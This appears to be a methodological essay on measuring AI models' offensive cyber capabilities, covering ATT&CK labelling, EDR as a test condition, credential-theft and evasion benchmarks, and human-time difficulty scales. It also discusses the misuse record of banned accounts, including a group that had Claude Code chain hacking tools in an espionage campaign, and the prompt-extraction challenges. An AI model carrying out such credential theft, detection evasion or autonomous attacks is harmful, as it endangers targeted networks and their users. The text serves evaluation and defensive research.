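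An evaluator could also require the model to use the credentials before the defenders respond. A model might copy them within three minutes, trigger an alert immediately and then spend twenty minutes deciding which computer to log in to. If an analyst disconnected the machine after ten minutes, the model would pass the simplest test and fail the other two.

Whether an agent steals credentials "without an alert" also depends on the detector. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran models against a copy of its own cloud research platform with the same defences as the live version. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.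 An evaluator with only the basic system would have judged the agent perfectly stealthy. The exercise didn't involve LSASS, but the same problem applies to EDR products, which differ in what they detect and in how customers configure them.

Evaluators also have to decide which alerts count. The EDR might raise an alert when the model brings a tool onto the computer, before trying to access LSASS. That alert would warn a real company, so a test of the whole operation should count it, though a test of LSASS access alone might not.

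The instructions matter for the same reason. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre finds attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That may reflect a lack of skill, but a model in a test often has no reason to be quiet. If the instructions don't ask a model to avoid detection and the score ignores alerts, it makes sense for the model to take the fastest approach. To find out whether it can be quiet, an evaluator has to ask for stealth and score it.

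### A second technique or a condition

In April 2026, ATT&CK replaced its Defense Evasion tactic with Stealth, which covers hiding an attack, and Defense Impairment, which covers weakening or disabling the defences. An evaluator could therefore label a monitored credential-theft task under both Credential Access and one of these tactics.

Two labels make sense if the model does two separate things, such as disabling a security product and then reading LSASS memory, because a defender could observe and respond to each act separately. Labeling only the theft would leave out disabling the product, which may have been the harder part, much as T1190 leaves out the work of developing an exploit.

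But a model can also avoid an alert by choosing a procedure that the EDR doesn't recognise. The theft is then its only act, and there may be no separate evasion technique to record. And if the EDR blocks a model that made no attempt to hide, an evasion label would describe something the model never did, even though the EDR caused the failure.

So it is better to treat the defences as a condition of the task, and to add a second label only when the task includes a separate act of hiding or of impairing defences. The condition should name the product, its settings, whether it alerts or blocks, and whether anyone responds. A Stealth label leaves out these details, which matter because a model that goes undetected by a basic antivirus program may fail against a well-configured EDR.

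The main argument for always using a second label is that a table of results by tactic would otherwise omit evasion, and a reader who wants to know how well models hide would have to search the conditions of every task. That is a real drawback, but separate rows can mislead. Suppose a model obtains credentials on 90% of unprotected machines and passes 50% of evasion tasks that involve other actions. Multiplying the two rates gives 45%, but the model's success rate at stealing credentials from a monitored machine could be far lower, because EDR products monitor LSASS especially closely. Measuring that rate requires testing both together. Another option is to include stealth in a single score, as the rating system SOLVE+ does.

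*AgentCyberRange* describes how models behave by sorting their actions into seven categories based on ATT&CK, with credential discovery and antivirus evasion in separate categories. This shows how the models divide their effort, but not how often they steal credentials from a computer that has antivirus software.

### What AI evaluations have tested

Google DeepMind treated evasion as a separate type of challenge. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTF challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The evasion challenges required the model to carry out an operation while avoiding detection by systems such as EDR. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50 challenges overall.

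It did best in a group of skills called operational security, succeeding on 40% of challenges. It succeeded on 30% for malware development, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't give the number of challenges in each group. If each challenge belongs to only one group, the percentages and totals fit 6 successes out of 15 for operational security and 1 out of 16 for exploitation.

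Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands, which the model often got wrong. They conclude that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers stay undetected. The 40% is weak support for this conclusion, because the group combines avoiding discovery, hiding who is behind an attack and adapting to circumstances, with no separate figure for avoiding EDR. Its challenges may also have been easier than those in the other groups. The paper reports results by skill and by difficulty tier but doesn't combine them, so readers can't check this. The model also didn't attempt the same operations without detection, so there is no way to measure how much difficulty the defences added.

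AISI's best-known results come from networks without defences. Its simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The attack includes credential theft, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

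AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models face no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the attacker starts with access to the network. The results are therefore good evidence that models can steal and use credentials as part of a long attack on a weakly defended company. They provide little evidence about a company with working EDR, a distinction AISI also makes. AISI plans to add endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges.

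Some other evaluations already include defences. AgentCyberRange lists defence evasion as a required skill for four of its eight simulated networks. Some networks have antivirus software that blocks suspicious files, and some have an AI defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. When antivirus software removed a program that gave a model remote access, models could alter the program and get back in. But they also repeatedly attacked decoy systems and left warnings in the logs. The score depends on how many computers the model takes over, so these warnings could lower it only if a defender reacted. Comparing the defended networks with the others wouldn't isolate the effect of the defences, because the networks also differ in size, layout and vulnerabilities. The benchmark also doesn't cover attacks on Windows domains, the company-wide login systems in which stolen LSASS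 credentials are most useful.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also describes simulated networks with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Its tasks are private, and the description explains the design but gives no scores.

*ZERO-APT* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It ran four attack systems, all using Claude Opus 4.7, through the same five scenarios against a defender at three levels of strength. The defender's true-positive rate, the share of malicious activity it correctly detected, rose from 3.3% at the weakest level to 49.1% at the strongest. The four systems performed about equally well against the weakest defender but differed as it became stronger, so a test using only the weakest defender would have made them look equally capable. Under the strongest defender, one failed step could end an entire attack if the system didn't change its plan in response.

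But even the weakest defender detected something, so the experiment has no undefended baseline. Its scenarios are also whole attacks, so the results don't show how much harder the defences made any single technique. *BypassGym* (2026) includes six commercial security products and a machine with none, but it tests whether a model can get a program to run, not whether it can steal credentials.

Other researchers have studied how detectable AI attackers are but haven't compared success rates. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) found records of its AI agents trying to access LSASS, but leaves it to later work to determine which actions would set off an alert. *StealthBench* (2026) had language models judge the stealth of 11 recorded attacks. It hasn't yet checked whether EDR products detect the same mistakes as the models, so an attack with a good stealth rating may not evade a real product.

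No published experiment appears to have had the same AI models attempt the same LSASS task with and without detection. An evaluator could do this fairly simply by making several copies of one Windows machine, keeping the account, credentials and instructions the same, and changing only the defence (none, EDR that alerts, or EDR that blocks). Each model would need many runs on every copy, even if it had already failed on one with weaker defences. Recording both thefts and alerts would show how much of the difficulty comes from obtaining the credentials and how much from staying unnoticed.

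## What results reported by technique show and hide

Few evaluators publish AI results by ATT&CK technique. The most detailed results cover NYU CTF Bench, which contains 200 CTF tasks from past CSAW security competitions. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) mapped these tasks to the ATT&CK techniques a solver needs, and used the tasks to test a system in which one model plans an attack and others carry out the steps. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) reused the mapping to test a successor that can search 1,298 write-ups of how competitors solved tasks from other competitions. One version of CRAKEN also searches a graph that links ideas in the write-ups.

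The table gives the number of tasks under eight of the techniques and how many each system solved. EnIGMA is an older system that Shao and colleagues included for comparison. All four results columns are for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Technique | Tasks | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | CRAKEN | CRAKEN with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for Client Execution (T1203) | 36 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
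| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | 17 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | 16 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brute Force (T1110) | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Exploitation for Credential Access (T1212) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Account Discovery (T1087) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

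Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, so the scores are no longer current, but the table is still a good example of how hard such results are to interpret.

The best system solved 19% of the T1203 tasks and 18% of the T1190 tasks, so the two techniques look about equally difficult. But either rate could come from tasks that were all hard, or from a few easy tasks among many that were far beyond the system. Unsecured Credentials, which covers passwords left in files and other exposed places, may be a mix of easy and hard tasks, because each of the four systems solved exactly 5 of its 16 tasks. If they all solved the same five, the 31% success rate is an average over an easy group and a hard group.

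The results in the T1190 row also depend on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none of the 17 tasks with EnIGMA and three with CRAKEN. An evaluator who used only EnIGMA could have reported that the model couldn't exploit public-facing applications. Chance may explain part of the difference, because 17 tasks are too few to measure a low success rate well.

Most techniques have far fewer tasks than that. The mapping covers 45 techniques, and 22 of them have a single task. One of these is OS Credential Dumping, which scores 100% in the table. The systems worked in a Linux environment, so the task almost certainly didn't involve stealing credentials from a running Windows computer, let alone one with EDR. For 29 of the techniques, none of the systems that Shao and colleagues list solved any task, but 21 of those techniques have only one task.

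A zero can also mislead because a task may require several techniques. If a model completes the first two steps but fails the third, it doesn't recover the hidden string, so every technique on the task counts as unsolved.

Totals across techniques can also mislead, because they may count the same technique more than once. Shao and colleagues state that CRAKEN "solves 25–30% more techniques than prior work". Their table supports this only if a technique counts again for each solved task that carries it, which gives 34 for CRAKEN, 27 for D-CIPHER and 26 for EnIGMA. If each technique counts once, the totals are 15, 15 and 14. CRAKEN mostly solved more tasks under techniques for which the other systems had also solved at least one.

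A system can solve more tasks and still have a lower technique count. The version of CRAKEN with the map solved 44 of the 200 tasks and the standard version solved 42, but the standard version has the higher technique count, 34 to 30. This can happen because some tasks have several technique labels and others have none.

### What separates solved tasks from unsolved ones

A reader would need to know which T1203 tasks a system solved to explain why it solved 7 and failed the other 29. Shao and colleagues list the tasks each system solved and the number of tasks under each technique, but not the techniques for each task. The closest group readers can examine is binary exploitation, the competition category in which the solver attacks a compiled program. Many of its 38 tasks probably carry the T1203 label.

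EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and the standard version of CRAKEN solved nine of these 38 tasks between them. All nine come from the competition's qualifying rounds, where tasks are usually easier than in the finals, and names such as "baby_boi" and "my_first_pwnie" suggest that the organisers wrote some of them for beginners. So the systems probably solved the easier tasks in the category, although the benchmark may include few binary exploitation tasks from the finals.

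Udeshi and colleagues describe five tasks in the category, which show how much the work varies. In one, the solver has to overwrite a value in memory so that the program passes a check. Another has a stack canary, a secret value that the solver has to recover before overwriting anything. In a third, the solver has to find where a library is in memory and then build an attack from pieces of code that are already there. An evaluator could reasonably give all three the same technique number.

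But the difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully explain the results, because removing one component of D-CIPHER can change them even when the tasks and their labels stay the same. D-CIPHER normally starts with a model that explores the task and writes instructions for the planner. The system failed all five tasks with this model and solved all five without it. In one case, the exploring model had misread a clue and misled the others. Removing it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on binary exploitation from 12.8% to 28.2%, though it made little difference in most other categories.

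Results also depend on when each run stops. Each attempt had a budget of $3, and with D-CIPHER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran out of money on 49% of the binary exploitation tasks. GPT-4o often stopped before reaching the limit. With CRAKEN, it gave up on 62% of all tasks, compared with 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these unsolved tasks may have been too hard for the models, while others might have been solved if the runs had continued.

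Udeshi and colleagues found that successful attempts took fewer steps than failed ones. They suggest that the system may solve only the easier tasks, which need fewer steps, or that it may succeed only when it happens to find the right approach early. A table of solves by technique would look the same in either case. Repeating each task many times would help to tell the two explanations apart, because a system that succeeded partly by luck should often fail when it tries the task again.

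### One technique on three operating systems

Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, has published results for individual techniques, broken down by operating system. In *Autonomous Adversaries*, Fetterman reports tests by Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. The testers asked three models from 2024 how to carry out particular techniques on Linux, macOS and Windows, with five rounds for each combination, and checked whether each answer contained suitable commands for that system. The table gives two of the models' scores on five techniques, in the order Linux, macOS, Windows.

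| Technique | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | 80%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Local account discovery (T1087.001) | 0%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Log Enumeration (T1654) | 20%, 80%, 60% | 100%, 80%, 40% |
| Credentials in Files (T1552.001) | 80%, 60%, 80% | 60%, 0%, 20% |
| Clearing logs (T1070.001 and T1070.002) | 40%, 20%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 80% |

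GPT-4o averaged 67% on local account discovery (listing the user accounts on a computer), but that figure doesn't match its performance on any of the three systems. A single score for the technique would hide the fact that the model failed every time on Linux.

GPT-4o probably knew how to list accounts on Linux, a basic task for any administrator. The scoring may have looked for particular commands when the model suggested others. If so, the 0% reflects the answer key more than the difficulty of the technique. With only five rounds per score, smaller differences, such as 80% against 60%, could easily be due to chance.

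ATT&CK's sub-technique numbers distinguish between operating systems for some techniques but not others. Clearing logs has one sub-technique for Windows and another for Linux and macOS, so an evaluator who reported results by sub-technique would separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80% on Windows from its zeros elsewhere. Local account discovery has a single number, T1087.001, for all three systems, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell which system the evaluator used.

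The tests also measured what the models wrote, since none of them had to act on a real computer. This helps explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on account discovery in the Splunk tests but 0% in the NYU CTF Bench results. In the Splunk tests it only had to name a suitable command, while in NYU CTF Bench it had to solve a whole competition task, of which account discovery was probably a small part. Neither score is much evidence of how well the model could list accounts during an attack.

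Fetterman compares the scores with five years of data on how often attackers use each technique. Ingress Tool Transfer, bringing tools onto a victim's computer, ranks eighth and appears in 20.75% of the data. Common techniques are not necessarily easy. Fetterman points out that a technique may be common because it often succeeds, because it is useful in many networks or because it takes little skill.

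### One task per technique

Evaluators have also designed tests around ATT&CK. The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB), from 2024, has 15 tasks, each meant to test one technique. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had the highest success rate on 3CB, at 73%, which is equivalent to solving 11 of the 15 tasks.

A benchmark with one task per technique can cover many stages of an attack with relatively few tasks, but each result covers only one procedure, one target and one set of starting information. The evaluator can't tell whether a model that solved the task could manage a harder form of the technique, or whether a model that failed could manage an easier one. Running the same task a hundred times would give a precise success rate for that task, but it wouldn't show how the model performs on other forms of the technique.

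MITRE's own framework for evaluating models, OCCULT (2025), includes multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods. DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of them correctly. These questions require fewer resources than tests on simulated computers, so an evaluator can include several for each technique. But asking more questions doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a model that recognises the right answer may still be unable to carry out the technique, especially if the hard part is dealing with unexpected errors.

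The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists 3CB alongside newer benchmarks such as ExploitGym, and cautions that these tests don't estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. The larger benchmarks of 2026 tend not to divide results by technique. ExploitGym separates tasks by the kind of software under attack, and CyberGym-E2E by how far the model gets in finding, triggering and repairing a flaw. Readers can usually learn more about difficulty from these divisions than from technique numbers, but the results are harder to compare with reports of real attacks.

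*CritBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that does use ATT&CK, tests attacks on the digital equipment in electricity substations. It tests five models on 81 tasks, which are mapped to ATT&CK's separate catalogue for industrial control systems. It also sorts the tasks into tiers of difficulty, which 3CB's single tasks can't provide.

The tiers and the techniques overlap heavily, however. The easier tiers contain mostly discovery and collection tasks, in which the model explores the system and gathers information, while the harder tiers contain mostly tasks in which it has to avoid detection or disrupt the physical process. Suppose a model solves 80% of the discovery tasks and 20% of the evasion tasks. The model may be particularly weak at evasion, or the evasion tasks may have been harder in other ways, for example because they had more steps. To tell which, the evaluator would need easy and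 hard tasks of both kinds.

### Technique labels and real attackers

Records of misuse also help test how much technique labels reveal. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity with Claude. They summarised what each account did and mapped the summaries to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. They chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the sample may not be typical even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

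Anthropic gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score has three components: the threat posed by the person or group behind the account, the model's contribution to the harm, and the harm that occurred or could have occurred. Anthropic adds the components, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Under multiplication, a zero on any component makes the total zero, so someone who used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim could score zero. Under addition, the other components still count toward that person's score.

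Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It measures how concerning the misuse is, which can differ greatly from how difficult it was. An intruder who uses Claude to run well-known tools inside a hospital's network could score higher than a hobbyist who writes an ingenious exploit and never uses it. The score also isn't an independent measure, because Anthropic designed it and calculated it partly from its own safety classifiers and intelligence.

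Accounts that used Claude for more techniques had only slightly higher risk scores. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques statistically accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Consistent with this weak relationship, the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain part of this rise.

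The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. Its activity covered 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each covered about as many, and several low-risk accounts covered more.

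According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because of the software it built around the model. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to publicly available hacking tools. Claude ran the tools and moved from one stage of the attack to the next, deciding what to do and which data to collect. ATT&CK has numbers for the separate acts but none for an AI system that chooses and links them. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover this.

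Tests of separate techniques also don't show how well a model recovers from failed steps. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at each of 30 independent steps would complete all 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so a model's chances of completing an attack depend heavily on whether it notices a failure and recovers from it.

The number of techniques was a weak indicator of risk, but some individual techniques were better indicators. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in the same network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. OS Credential Dumping, the use of web shells (programs that give an attacker continuing control of a web server) and a few other techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. These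 labels would therefore help someone choose which accounts to investigate first.

The scoring may have produced some of this pattern. Anthropic scores techniques as well as accounts, and Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest weights. If those weights affect an account's total, accounts that use these techniques will score higher almost by definition. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill, which is part of the score, and found that removing it barely changed the ranking of the accounts. They don't report the same check for the technique weights.

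Very common labels were much less informative. Malware development, T1587.001, applied to 560 of the 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues' examples of capability development range from code that inserts a malicious library into another program to scripts that manage large numbers of online accounts. The first usually takes much more knowledge of the operating system than the second, so a reader can learn little from the label about what Claude helped an attacker do.

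Even a label that marks higher risk may be a poor indicator of skill. Lateral movement and credential dumping are both concerning because they suggest that an attacker is already inside someone's network. But a result labeled credential dumping may have required only running Mimikatz on an unprotected computer.

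## Measuring difficulty by how long people take

One way to measure a task's difficulty is to time how long people take to complete it. Suppose a model solves a T1190 task that takes a security professional ten minutes and fails one that takes two days. Those two times are far more informative than a 50% success rate for the technique.

Solving times can come from competition records, timed sessions with hired experts, or estimates by someone who hasn't done the task. These times depend on who does the task and when timing starts, so two tasks with the same published time may not be equally hard.

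### First-solve times in Cybench

Competition records are an easy source of times, because the competitors have already done the tasks. The usual measure is first-solve time, which runs from a task's release until the first team solves it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rate the difficulty of 40 CTF tasks from four competitions, with times ranging from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Many competitions also give each task a points value, but organisers set the points by judgement before anyone has competed.

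Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each of 40 tasks. Between them, the models solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the tasks with longer times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, with 7.

The test conditions may partly explain this sharp boundary. Each model could take only 15 steps and could see only the original instructions and its last three steps. Both limits hurt more on long tasks than on short ones. But the boundary stayed the same when the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts, or when they added web search or a more flexible command line.

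The researchers also gave hints by dividing each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. With these questions and the more flexible command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a first-solve time of over two hours. The competitors had no such help, so their time did not measure the difficulty of the work the model had to do. A solving time measures a task's difficulty only for a solver who starts with the same information as the people who were timed.

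The 11-minute limit is now out of date. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, estimated that the best models it tested in 2026 could solve half of the security tasks that take people about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### What a first-solve time includes

A first-solve time is the fastest result among hundreds or thousands of teams. It shows how quickly the best competitors can solve a task when things go well, and it tends to fall as more teams enter, even if the task stays the same.

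First-solve time also ignores everyone who solves the task later. Suppose one team spots the trick in task A after 20 minutes and the others need six hours, while every team solves task B in 30 minutes. Task A has the shorter first-solve time, but task B is easier for almost everyone. The gap between the best teams and other people can be large. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the harder CTF tasks in its research were very difficult for both novices and technical users.

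Teams can also split the work, so a first-solve time of 30 minutes might mean half an hour of work by one person or two and a half hours of combined work by five.

First-solve time runs from when the organisers release a task, but a team may not open it until much later. If the strongest teams leave a task for six hours and one of them then solves it in ten minutes, its first-solve time is 6 hours and 10 minutes. Teams may leave a task because it is worth few points or because none of their members like that kind of problem.

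Time spent waiting also counts. A program that guesses passwords for five hours adds five hours to the measured time, even though starting it may take only a few minutes. This makes techniques hard to compare, because some involve much more waiting than others. Brute Force (T1110) can take hours of computing with very little thought, whereas a short exploit that needs almost no computing can take hours to work out.

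Cybench's four competitions also recorded their results differently, so Zhang and colleagues had to work out the times in four ways:

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | How the researchers obtained the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved every challenge, counted from the start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each task's release |
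| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the competition |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Announcements that the organisers posted by hand |

The HackTheBox times may be too long, because the first team to solve a task may not have been one of the eight that solved them all. The HKCert times involve more guesswork. Organisers announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition that four teams had solved the MOTP task. Zhang and colleagues recorded 52 minutes, assuming the task was released with a second group of tasks four hours after the start. They thought this likely partly because the organisers had rated the task easy. If MOTP was available from the start, its first-solve time is more than five times as long. The 52-minute figure therefore depends partly on the kind of subjective rating that first-solve times are supposed to replace.

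A task that nobody solves has no first-solve time. If researchers drop such tasks, they remove the hardest part of the scale. It would be better to record a task left unsolved after a 48-hour competition as "more than 48 hours", though this means little if no strong team tried it.

### Average times in AIRTBench

Averaging over many people avoids relying on the fastest team, but the average can still be misleading. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 CTF challenges in which the target is an AI system. The challenges come from Crucible, a platform where people also attempt them, so the researchers could compare the models with human users. The table shows five of the challenges. Most models had ten attempts at each, and the model times cover only successful attempts.

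| Challenge | People who solved it | Average human time | Models that solved it | Model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pieceofcake | 9 of 10 | 0.5 hours | 9 | 0.4 to 3.7 minutes |
| extractor | 212 of 768 | 18.7 hours | 1 | 5.3 minutes |
| bear4 | 148 of 180 | 41.6 hours | 9 | 0.4 to 1.4 minutes |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | 1,296.5 hours | 3 | 0.3 to 18.4 minutes |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 | 2,439.9 hours | 0 | None |

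The average for turtle equals 54 days without a break, so the human times almost certainly include nights, weekends and long periods when people had put the challenge aside. One slow person can also dominate an average over four people. If three users each took ten hours and the fourth finished seven months after starting, the average would be about 1,300 hours.

Dawson and colleagues say that models solve hard challenges over 5,000 times as efficiently as people, based on comparing a person's elapsed time with the length of a model's successful run. The three models that solved the turtle challenge each succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and the table leaves out the time they spent on the nine failed attempts. The results still show that models can be very quick when they succeed.

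The average times are a poor measure of difficulty. On average, people took more than twice as long on bear4 as on extractor, yet nine models solved bear4 and only one solved extractor. The share of people who succeeded is a better guide for this pair, at 82% for bear4 and 28% for extractor. An average time can include only people who finished, so it leaves out the 556 who tried extractor and failed.

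AIRTBench also shows that human times can vary widely for one kind of attack. Dawson and colleagues map the challenges to ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two of them, extractor and probe, involve getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, and both are rated "easy". The average human time was 18.7 hours for extractor and 682.8 hours for probe. The two look about equally hard for models, since only one model solved each, in one of ten attempts.

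### From solving time to a probability of success

With reliable times for enough tasks, researchers can estimate how a model's chance of success changes as tasks get longer. They use an equation from item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers developed to compare students who answered different questions:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The discrimination, *a*, sets how quickly success falls as difficulty rises. When *a* is high, the model solves nearly everything below its level and almost nothing above it, while a low *a* makes the change gradual.

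Researchers can't observe *β* directly, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, uses human time instead. Its method treats log₂ *t* as the difficulty, where *t* is the time a person needs. It uses a logarithm because ratios between times seem to matter more than differences. An extra hour makes a one-minute task much longer but hardly changes a forty-hour one.

The model's ability then also becomes a time, *h*:

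*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and *a* is 1, its chance of success is 73% on a 30-minute task, 27% on a two-hour task and 12% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 23 minutes, so anyone who quotes a horizon has to give the success rate too.

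This version of the equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two. It also gives a model the same chance of success on all tasks that take people the same time, so a one-hour exploitation task and a one-hour credential task count as equally hard, even if the model's training data include a guide to one of them.

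### Timed experts and estimates

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a study from earlier that year in which Peters applied METR's method to offensive security. He combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from command-line questions that take a second or less to a CTF task with a first-solve time of about 25 hours.

Only the 40 Cybench tasks had times from real competitors. Peters timed himself on some of the shortest tasks and estimated the rest. For three of the benchmarks, he estimated times for a few tasks by hand, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate more, and reviewed its answers. He is a software engineer by trade and says he had to rely more heavily on AI as the tasks became longer and more complex.

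The best models in the study had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every 5 months. METR had found a horizon of about 60 minutes for software tasks. Peters suggests several reasons for the gap, including that a single wrong step can make an exploit fail with little feedback, while a programmer usually has more chances to find and correct a mistake.

Another reason is that the human times for Cybench tasks were first-solve times, which come from the fastest team in a competition. If a task takes a typical professional an hour and the fastest team ten minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for a ten-minute task. Peters also used these times as reference points when he estimated the other CTF tasks, so those estimates could also be too low. In a later discussion of the study, he agreed that this could be a significant reason for his low horizons.

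Chance also affected the results, because each model tried each task once and few tasks took longer than ten minutes. The small o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Peters thinks this was most likely noise.

For the next study, Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* advertised paid work for security professionals, who would provide real solving times on tasks matched to their skills. Peters reports on a funding page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, that ten practitioners took part and that the work led to the creation of Lyptus.

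Matching tasks to skills makes sense, because a web specialist's time on a memory exploit might include a day spent learning about memory errors. But the resulting times are for specialists and will be too short for most other professionals. Ten people are also few for the study's 291 tasks. Timing each task three times would mean about 87 tasks per person, many of them taking hours, so some of the times probably still come from estimates or competition records.

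The Decoder reports that the horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024.

Progress can't explain most of the jump from Peters's 6 minutes to Lyptus's three hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a full year would raise a 6-minute horizon to about 26 minutes. The remaining sevenfold difference presumably comes from the tasks, the human times and the test conditions. The two growth rates are much closer than the horizons. If every human time in a study is too short by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor but the doubling time stays the same. Horizon studies can therefore be fairly reliable about the speed of progress even when their absolute times are wrong, but an evaluator who wants to know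 how hard one particular task is needs accurate absolute times.

The Lyptus study also shows how much a horizon depends on the model's token budget, the amount of text it can process during a task. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The tasks and human times were the same, so the larger budget made the horizon 3.4 times as long. At the recent rate of progress, new models would take about ten months to bring the same gain.

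A token limit can also make a long search for an unknown flaw look harder than it is, as the $10 limit did in CyberGym-E2E. Evaluators should therefore report the budget and how often the model reached it, alongside the human time.

Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so evaluators often use expert estimates. AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company, is one such estimate. An estimate can leave out sleep and idle time, and it doesn't depend on the fastest of a thousand teams. But the expert has to imagine the mistakes and dead ends that would slow someone down, and readers can't check the figure until somebody does the task. A single total is also little help in judging the difficulty of the techniques within the task. The average for The Last Ones is about 38 minutes per step, but stealing credentials might take five minutes and reaching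 the right computer half a day.

### How well human time predicts difficulty for a model

Researchers can test whether log human time is a good substitute for *β* by fitting the equation without assuming that the two are linearly related. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this with METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. METR had typically timed about four attempts at each task by software engineers and averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it couldn't get valid times and used an expert's value.

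Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ *t* with a curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which could rise at different rates but never fall. The best-fitting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On these tasks, a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

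The curve also predicted results better than the straight line on tasks left out of the fitting. It did so on all 12 measures, with the largest gains for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

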